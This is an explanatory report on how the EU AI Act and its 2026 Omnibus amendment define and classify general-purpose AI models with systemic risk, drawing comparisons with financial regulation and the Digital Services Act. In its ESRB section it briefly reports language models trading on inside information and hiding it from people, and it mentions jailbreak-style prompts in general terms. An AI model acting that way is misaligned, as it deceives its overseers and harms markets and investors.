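# Systemic risks from frontier AI in European regulation and policy debate

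## Frontier models and the European bodies that deal with them

The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is the main European law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies in every member state directly, without separate national laws. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers of the most capable GPAI models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", which roughly means harm that can spread at scale across the Union.

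### A moving frontier

People who work on AI policy use the term "frontier model" for any AI model at or near the most advanced capabilities that exist at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a frontier model while legislators negotiated the AI Act, but it has long since fallen behind. The term is not a category of the Act. The nearest equivalent there is the GPAI model with systemic risk, and the two groups overlap but are not identical.

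Two comparisons show how quickly AI has improved. In November 2023, a month before the political agreement on the Act, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. GPT-4 got about 39% right, both on the full test and on its most demanding subset. Two years later, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on that subset. Progress in mathematics was similar. In July 2024, a week before the Act entered into force, Google DeepMind announced that two specialised programs had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini, a general-purpose model, solved five of six in ordinary language within the contest's four and a half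 hours.

Both comparisons end in 2025, and models have improved since. Exam results are also weak evidence of danger, because a model can excel at olympiad problems and still be harmless. But they do illustrate a difficulty for any law on this subject, since models keep changing after legislators have settled the text.

### Models and the products around them

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition for today's technology, in which a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture determines how a computer combines them to turn an input into an output. An AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and the model that powered it in early 2023 was GPT-3.5.

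The legislators made much the same distinction in recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. They described models as essential components of AI systems, but noted that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. They also listed the ways a model can reach the market, including as a download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive answers.

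A flaw in one frontier model can affect many products. If a certain way of phrasing a request makes a model give instructions it should refuse, then a bank's help desk, a tutoring app and a programming assistant that run on that model could all start out with the same weakness. The companies behind these products can add filters, but they usually cannot retrain the model and may not know that the weakness exists. A provider that serves its model through an API can correct it centrally for every product that uses the API, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

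Some faults, however, lie in what developers add to a model. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures for users, but Sun and colleagues observe that this remedy changed the system, while the disputed data may already have been embedded in the model.

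It therefore matters whether a rule addresses the model or the system, and the boundary between them is less clear than recital 97 suggests. Sun and colleagues collected definitions from academic papers and from more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They found that many of the model definitions only describe a model by its relation to a system, or define a subtype such as the GPAI model without saying what a model is. This can make it unclear whether a company that alters a product has altered the model, and so whose duties apply.

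### Two ways of regulating

For AI systems, the Act ties duties to intended use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers "high-risk" uses, which the law permits under strict conditions. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides on credit, and safety components in transport or in robot-assisted surgery. The third level, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, is subject to transparency rules. Everything else is free of obligations, and the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that this would be 85% of AI systems.

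Under this scheme, a system's risk level depends on what it is used for and hardly at all on how capable it is. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even though a far more capable one that suggests recipes is not.

A GPAI model does not fit such a scheme, because it has no single intended use. The legislators therefore wrote a separate chapter for these models, Chapter V. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, stresses how far this chapter departs from the rest of the law by regulating models rather than systems. All providers of GPAI models have some basic duties, and heavier duties depend on what a model can do and how widely it may have effects.

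The two sets of rules can apply to the same product. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on another company's GPAI model, the software company is responsible for the high-risk system and the model's provider is responsible for the model, whose rules still apply after it is built into another product. The Act has no category for AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as produce text. In its published answers to companies' questions, the European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and also count as a system, so both sets of rules cover it, though it called its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

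Each approach partly makes up for a weakness in the other. Rules on use address harms close to the people who suffer them, but they apply product by product, so a defect shared by a hundred products has to be dealt with a hundred times. Rules on models address the defect once, at its source, but they require a provider to think about uses it did not choose and may never hear of.

### Who makes, enforces and influences the rules

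Three institutions make EU law in this field. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes it. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, in which national ministers sit, can amend the proposal and must both agree to it. The law that changed the AI Act in 2026 followed this path. According to the Council's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the Commission submitted its proposal on 19 November 2025. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and the Council followed on 29 June. Parliament and the Council can also block some later changes. For example, the Commission may on its own initiative adapt the threshold above which the law presumes that a model belongs to the most capable group, but either institution has three months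 to object and can extend that period by three more.

Despite its name, the European Council is a different body, which brings together the heads of state or government and sets the Union's political direction. It passes no laws and has no authority over AI companies, though the Commission and the ministers take its requests seriously.

Under the European Union's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), the Commission alone supervises and enforces the chapter on general-purpose AI models, and it must entrust the work to its AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Under the definition attached to the European Union's *Article 75*, a legal reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. National regulators, described on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*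 page, oversee most AI systems. They can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when they need help with a case of their own, but they cannot use those powers themselves.

Four further bodies advise:

- The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and the national authorities and helps to coordinate them, but it cannot give orders to a company.
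- The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and national authorities on GPAI models. It can send the Office a formal warning about a model, a "qualified alert", but the decision on what to do next stays with the Commission.
- The Advisory Forum gives companies, civil society and academics a place to advise the Board and the Commission. Its opinions bind nobody.
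- The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's own scientific service. It contributes research and technical analysis and has no regulatory power.

Think tanks and campaign groups are not part of this structure. They publish proposals, answer public consultations and talk to officials, but they can only have an effect by persuading someone who has the power to act.

### The timetable and the AI Omnibus

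The Act applies in stages, and the stages for models differ from those for high-risk systems:

- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 February 2025: the first bans apply.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of GPAI model providers apply to new models.
- 27 July 2026: the amending regulation, the "AI Omnibus", enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI rules, including by fines, begin.
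- 2 August 2027: GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply too.
- 2 December 2027: the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply, 16 months later than the original date.
- 2 August 2028: the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply, a year later than the original date.

For a year, then, providers of new models had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines.

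The Omnibus is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the duties of frontier model providers, and it left these articles unchanged: Articles 51 to 55, on the classification of GPAI models and their providers' duties; Articles 88 to 94, on the Commission's powers over those providers; and Article 101, on fines.

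The Omnibus did change how the Commission approves codes of practice, which providers can follow to show that they meet their duties. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity throughout the Union, but the Omnibus removed that option. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. According to the recitals, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies with the law. A provider may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

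In a larger change, the AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same company or corporate group. A firm that makes both a model and the chatbot built on it therefore has one supervisor under the Act. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the start of these powers to 2 August 2026. National authorities still supervise AI in several sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products such as medical devices. They also supervise the more usual case of a company building its product on another company's model.

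Some smaller amendments also affect models. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's provider, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Model providers may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Member states that consult the Scientific Panel may have to pay its experts at the rate the Commission pays.

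The Act also requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" for enforcement. The clause sets no budget or staff number, and it applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the annual EU budget negotiations still determine how many people the Office can assign to its enlarged task.

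## What European law means by a systemic risk

Two definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act determine what the extra duties for the most capable models are about. Under point 64, "high-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced GPAI models. Point 65 uses that term to define systemic risk. Its wording, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is one long sentence with four elements:

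- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact must come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

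A risk must meet all four conditions. The Act defines risk in general as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a harm can count before it has happened, and a very severe one can count even if it is unlikely.

### The four elements, with examples

Help with making a chemical or biological weapon can meet the first element if a frontier model gives an attacker much more help than older models do. Fake nude images of real people do great harm but don't meet it, because image models well behind the frontier already produce them.

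Which risks count as systemic depends on how the word "specific" is read. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) considers three meanings. The word could refer to a category of harm, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, but then hardly anything would qualify, because older models can contribute to these categories too. It could refer to the level of risk, so that a harm qualifies if it is significantly more likely or more severe with the most advanced models. Or it could cover any risk that arises from abilities the most advanced models have, even if lesser models share them. Writing text is such an ability, so false statements and discrimination would qualify easily.

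Hacker and colleagues would prefer this last, broad meaning but conclude that the law supports the one about levels. That meaning fits the Act's general definition of risk and recital 110, which describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities. The Act also measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if the ability to write text were enough.

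Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a major blackout with an older model and a 1 in 100 chance with a frontier model. The tenfold increase would make the risk specific. If the chance were 1 in 100 with either model, the risk would not be specific, even though the public would face the same danger.

Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are a hard case for the definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the legal argument depends on whether better models hallucinate less. If they do, the risk is not specific to them, unless people believe their rarer errors more readily and so come to greater harm. Hacker and colleagues regard that exception as, at best, a narrow basis for counting hallucinations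 as a systemic risk.

The second element is a significant effect on the Union market. A biased model that many employers and lenders use would have such an effect, because it keeps suitable people out of jobs and restricts others' access to credit, which distorts the economy as well as being unjust. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man to the murder of children. The error seriously wronged him, but an isolated error of that kind does not significantly affect the market.

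Harm to democratic debate is more difficult to classify, because it is hard to value in money. On a narrow view, only economic effects count. The AI Act rests partly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union pass laws to make its internal market work. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader view, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market. They point out that the definition refers to a market impact "due to" effects on rights, but concede that this is not conclusive, since it still treats the market impact as separate from those effects. The dispute probably matters little for sudden disasters, because an epidemic or a long power cut would disrupt trade anyway, but it matters more for slow and diffuse harms.

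Under the third element, a model can have that impact through its reach or through its effects on the listed interests. A model that enables an attacker to shut down hospital networks would qualify through its effects on health and safety, even if few people used it. A model that writes slogans for a few dozen advertising agencies would not qualify, because its reach is small and bad slogans threaten none of those interests.

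The fourth element concerns the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build on it, to the people who use their products. A prompt that gets a model to give instructions it should refuse can work in every product built on that model, so this weakness meets the element. The components that AlienChat's developers added to their chatbot do not meet it, because they affected only that application.

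The Code of Practice names four risks for special attention and lists characteristics that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic. According to Hacker and colleagues, these include high speed, compounding effects, damage that is hard to reverse, and "asymmetric impact", which roughly means that a few people or events can cause very large harm.

### Older meanings in finance and platform law

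The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it concerns how failures spread. If one bank cannot repay a second, the second may be unable to repay a third. Depositors who see one bank fail may also withdraw their money from others that were sound until then. Since 2010, EU law has defined the term as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. Kaufman and Scott's widely cited academic definition likewise concerns the breakdown of a whole system rather than of its individual parts.

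No bank in such a chain needs to be unusual, because much of the damage comes from the connections between banks. Hacker and colleagues therefore object to a definition of systemic risk that depends on the advanced capabilities of single models. They argue that it contradicts decades of research on interactions. For example, if several banks use different models trained on similar data, the models may all fail in the same way at the same time, even though none is remarkable on its own.

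The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, takes a third approach. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of their services. The DSA does not define the term. Instead, Article 34 sets out four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
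- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The DSA's list is open-ended and so easy to adapt. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues object that this also leaves its meaning open to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms. Hacker and colleagues still prefer it to the AI Act's definition. The DSA does not require a platform to be among the most advanced or a harm to affect the Union market. It also deals with harm that spreads from user to user on a platform, while the AI Act is concerned with harm that passes from a model into the products built on it.

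A viral fake video in which the head of a bank announces its insolvency would pose a systemic risk in the financial sense if frightened depositors could bring down other banks as well. Under the DSA, a very large platform may have to examine whether its recommendation system amplifies such videos. Under the AI Act, a model provider would first have to ask whether its advanced model makes this kind of fraud significantly more likely or more damaging than older tools do. It might well not, because convincing fakes do not require a frontier model.

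The AI Act and the DSA can also overlap. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, when a very large platform embeds an AI model, its risk management under the DSA counts as fulfilling the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this only works if companies examine the combined effects of the model and the platform. Their example is Grok, which produced large numbers of sexualised images of people on X without their consent. A review of either the model or the platform alone could miss part of the risk, which depends on both how easily the model produces such images and how far the platform spreads them.

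### How AI could destabilise finance

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system as a whole. In December 2025, its Advisory Scientific Committee published the study *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) start from five known sources of financial instability and ask which features of AI might make them worse.

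The first source is a liquidity mismatch, as when a bank promises depositors their money at any time but has lent most of it out for years. The second is common exposure, where many institutions hold the same risk, and the third is interconnectedness, where one failure passes losses to others. The fourth is a lack of substitutes for a critical supplier. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disabled millions of Windows devices. The last is leverage, the use of debt, which magnifies booms and busts.

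They then identify eleven existing features of AI that can feed these sources:

| Feature of AI | How it can cause or amplify instability |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of monitoring | Firms and authorities overlook indirect exposures, and discover only in a crisis that a failing service has no substitute. |
| Few providers | Many institutions depend on the same company and cannot easily switch if a software fault or ransomware attack hits it. |
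| Similar models | Institutions take similar positions and react to shocks in the same way, which deepens market swings. |
| Excessive trust | Good results in calm times encourage risk-taking. When an error comes to light, users abandon the tool all at once. |
| Speed | Traders react faster to a shock, and people have less time to stop a process that has gone wrong. |
| Opacity | Firms can hide their exposures, as happened with the insurer AIG before 2008, and partners rush to leave when they find out. |
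| Malicious use | Criminals or hostile states attack payment systems, or persuade investors to take a position and then bet against it. |
| Hallucinations | Many investors act on the same false information and sell in a hurry once they discover the error. |
| Dependence on past data | Models judge rare events poorly, so institutions take too much risk, and often the same risk. |
| Unsettled legal status | A court ruling, for instance on copyright, could disable a provider that customers cannot replace. |
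| Inscrutability | Unexpected behaviour or a newly found flaw triggers a run on positions that investors took on a model's advice. |

The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five sources of instability, and the small number of providers and the similarity of models contribute to four each. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that these counts do not measure how dangerous a feature is. They also discuss two features that AI might acquire in future. People could lose control of it, or rely on it so completely that they can no longer do the work themselves.

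The study maps possible mechanisms for a crisis but does not estimate how likely one is. Some of its evidence is reassuring. In past "flash crashes", in which high-speed trading made prices collapse, prices quickly recovered and few institutions suffered. A survey of 85 EU banks in spring 2023 found that most had no short-term plans to use AI in the areas it covered, and very few used language models. However, Cecchetti and colleagues note that the survey was probably already out of date when they wrote.

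They think that existing financial rules can probably cope, but only after adjustment. Their main proposals are:

- Capital and liquidity: regulators should adjust how much loss-absorbing capital and readily available money banks must hold, to account for more frequent cyberattacks and faster withdrawals. Supervisors could demand more from a bank that uses AI carelessly.
- Large exposures: limits on how much a bank can risk on one counterparty may also need adjustment.
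- Trading halts: the "circuit breakers" that stop trading after a sharp price movement may need to cover more markets and act more often.
- Insider trading: legislators may need to amend the rules, since language models have in some cases traded on inside information and concealed it from people.
- Central bank lending: emergency loans may have to reach more kinds of institution, and reach them faster.
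- Labels: funds, insurers and others could have to disclose when and how their products use AI.
- A stake in the outcome: AI providers could have to bear part of the losses they cause, and institutions that use AI could have to show that they understand it.

Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that supervisors have more specialist staff, better computing resources and, ideally, their own AI tools, so that they do not depend on the companies whose products they examine. They also want authorities to pool resources across borders, enforce the rules credibly and control the risks of their own use of AI. Competition and consumer protection policy would complement these measures.

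A weakness of the proposals is that the financial authorities responsible for stability cannot regulate AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. Making providers bear losses would therefore require action by someone else and clearer rules on who is liable. Cecchetti and colleagues also acknowledge that the concentration of providers and the similarity of their models may require fundamental changes beyond current financial rules. This is in tension with their view that adjusted tools will probably be enough.

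They describe the AI Act as a law that protects individuals and is therefore insufficient against most of the dangers they list. That description fits the Act's rules on recruitment or credit scoring better than its chapter on GPAI models, which does address harm to society as a whole. But their criticism also applies to that chapter, because they attribute financial instability to how firms choose to use AI, whereas Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by what a model can do. Banks that all follow similar, ordinary models could cause a crisis that would not meet the Act's definition.

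### Is it enough to be among the most advanced models?

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the regulated group if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation. The second is that the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. On a plain reading, being among the most advanced models is enough, and nobody has to show that a model could cause a particular harm.

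The European Commission reads the article this way in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a provider's extra duties begin as soon as its model meets either condition. *Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya and also published by the Commission, supports this reading. The legislators reasoned that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities should count as presenting those risks. Later in the recital, they described the computation threshold as creating a presumption of systemic risk itself.

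Hacker and colleagues disagree, arguing that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient because the Act defines systemic risk separately. In their view, a model must also pose a risk that is significant, specific to those capabilities and able to spread along the value chain. Otherwise, they say, the law would treat a model as systemically risky even if near-perfect safeguards prevented it from causing systemic harm.

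Under the Act, a provider whose model meets the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can argue that the model lacks the highest capabilities, or that it presents no systemic risk "for other reasons". A highly capable model is therefore not necessarily classified as posing a systemic risk. But the exception also suggests that legislators expected the provider to show that there is no risk, rather than expecting the Commission to show first that there is one.

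The Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for this exception. Under its guidelines, a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This seems right, because a provider that avoided classification because of its safeguards would also avoid the duty to maintain them.

In practice, the two readings differ over who has to act while the facts are uncertain. Suppose a new model matches the best models on general tests, but its developer removed all material on biology and hacking from the training data. On the Commission's reading, the extra duties apply at once and continue while officials consider the developer's arguments. If Hacker and colleagues are right, the duties would not apply unless the model also posed a systemic risk, which may be impossible to know at that stage. The legislators noted in recital 111 that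 a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after release. On the second reading, a developer could therefore avoid the duty to look for risks if no one had yet found any.

For that reason, and because of the wording of Article 51, the Commission's reading is stronger. The Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

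Even on the Commission's reading, Article 3(65) still matters after classification, because it defines the "systemic risks" that providers in the regulated group must assess and reduce. A company could accept that its model belongs to the group and still deny that it has to examine discrimination. Hacker and colleagues think large-scale discrimination does qualify, though they describe the research on whether bias grows with model size as mixed. Their argument depends heavily on how widely people use and trust advanced models, and a company could reply that this reflects popularity rather than capability.

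Their larger objection is that the law itself defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, so the definition's meaning shifts whenever better ones appear. A model can drop out of the leading group even if its risks and uses haven't changed. A dangerous ability can also stop being specific to frontier models once older or cheaper models acquire it, just when more people can misuse it. The fixed computation threshold slows the first effect but not the second.

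Hacker and colleagues propose removing two conditions from the definition, the restriction to the most advanced models and the requirement of a market impact. They accept that legislators may want to impose the heaviest duties only on some providers, selected for instance by computation, benchmark scores, release date or company size. But they think the Act should then present this as a choice about whom to regulate, without implying that other models cannot cause systemic harm.

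A defender of the present text could answer that the harms of older models are better understood and that other laws already deal with many of them, while new capabilities may bring harms that nobody has experience with. This is a good reason for stricter duties at the frontier, but it is less convincing for hallucinations in an ordinary chatbot. Such a chatbot usually falls outside the AI Act's high-risk uses, and it falls outside the DSA unless it is part of a very large platform or search engine.

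## How a model is classified as posing systemic risk

A GPAI model is classified as posing systemic risk mainly on the basis of how much computation was used to train it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the law presumes that a GPAI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. Both routes apply only to GPAI models, which the Commission identifies using a separate test.

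### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act describes general-purpose AI (GPAI) models by their "significant generality" and the wide range of tasks they can perform, but it sets no compute threshold for qualifying as one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

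The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It chose 10^23 FLOP as the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, because recital 98 names a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The draft figure was ten times lower, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it after concluding that the small models among its examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which the Act was not really meant to cover.

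The test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech passes it but is not a GPAI model, because it performs only one narrow task. A model that fails the test is still a GPAI model if it is exceptionally versatile.

### Measuring the computation

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a language model at 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much, which makes six operations in all. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

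6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold, and the model passes it after about 4.2 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through training. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would stay below the threshold, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger model resembles Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta reported that it has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

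A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. For example, if 16,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they take about 65 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission lets providers choose between the two methods.

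Under recital 111, the total includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and the production of synthetic data (training data generated by other models). In its answers to companies' questions, the Commission said that computation used to generate synthetic data counts only if the data are not publicly accessible, and that computation used to train the model that generated them does not count. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore exceed the threshold if the company used another 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private data, but not if the data were public.

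Later training by the same provider also counts towards the threshold, because the Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, even if the versions are sold under different names. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its release. This reading can also favour providers, as the Commission accepts that the grace period for models released before August 2025 can cover a version released today if it descends from the same training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because this can depend on unpublished details of the training.

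### How the legislators arrived at a threshold

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament proposed duties for every provider of a "foundation model", then the term for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Under Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, providers would have had to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever the size of their model.

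Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise that would reserve the heavier duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size. They argued that the risks lie in how people use AI and not in the technology itself, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They also worried that European developers such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany would have to pay for compliance while trying to catch up with American competitors that had far more money.

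Parliament's negotiators replied that self-regulation would leave the burden with smaller companies that build on the models and cannot fix them. Their objection was strong. The worry about European developers was also reasonable, but that worry supported exempting small developers more than exempting the largest ones.

On 8 December 2023, after three days of talks, the negotiators reached a political agreement on two tiers of duties, with basic duties for all GPAI providers and heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers could use codes of practice to show compliance, which gave the three governments part of what they had asked for, but the duties themselves were binding.

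The threshold between the two tiers fell just below the leading model of the time, GPT-4, which outside estimates put at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and above nearly all other models. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a reporting threshold ten times higher. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the European threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. Only a handful of companies were developing such models at that point.

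### Notification and rebuttal

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it. The two weeks can start before training. Companies reserve chips and money for a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they begin. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission once it had settled on its plan, perhaps months before there was a model to test. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring the total.

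Providers give their compute estimate in the notification to two significant figures, such as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how they calculated it. They file the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform described on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

Read literally, Article 52 requires providers to notify the European Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little computation its training took. The Commission nevertheless does not expect notification of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Small developers therefore do not have to compare their models with the world's best, but officials have to identify for themselves any model that reaches high-impact capabilities with less computation.

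A provider can argue in its notification that its model should be exempted. Suppose a company plans to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model for translating and summarising legal texts, and expects it to score far below the leading models on general tests. It could submit those forecasts and details of the model's architecture, training data and tools. The burden of proof is on the company, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

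The European Commission considers how far a model exceeds the computation threshold, so a company that had used 50 times as much computation as another would have a harder case for rebutting the classification. Because the standard moves as better models appear, scores that put a model among the leaders in 2024 might support a rebuttal in 2026.

A provider's duties apply while the Commission considers such arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and let it see the file. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information proves to have been seriously wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

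The rules are less clear about a model that was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Article 52 lets a provider rebut the classification when it notifies the model, and provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated. The Commission says that it may consider new information after a notification and may set conditions for a future review. It could therefore lift the classification from an older model, but the provider is not entitled to this.

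### Designation and the published list

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. According to recital 111, they include:

- the quality or size of the training data;
- the number of business customers and end users;
- the kinds of input and output;
- the model's autonomy and scalability;
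- the tools it can use.

The European Commission must weigh the criteria together. It can amend the annex by a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block. The Commission considers that autonomy and access to tools could be decisive for models that power AI agents. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP might be a candidate for classification if it could operate computers for hours without supervision and thousands of companies had connected it to their systems.

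The duties begin when the provider learns of the designation. After six months it can ask for a reassessment if it gives "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

A different kind of designation applies when a provider should have notified the Commission about a model but did not. The provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities, and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify. If duties began only at designation, a provider could postpone them by hiding a model.

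The Commission must also publish a list of GPAI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for the first version. The list should include both models that passed the threshold and models the Commission designated, so the regulated group can be large even if the Commission has designated none.

Unofficial claims that the European Commission designated a model in May 2026 remain unconfirmed. The Commission's page on what changed on 2 August 2026, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, mentions the duty to notify and the AI Office's discussions with providers of the most advanced models, but no designation. The page is not a register of decisions, so the Commission could have designated a model without mentioning it there.

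### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained. In the European Commission's view, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If it cannot find out or estimate that amount, it uses a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold instead:

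| Original model | Does the modifier know the original computation? | Limit for the modification |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Any systemic-risk model | No | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other GPAI model, 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Any other GPAI model | No | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

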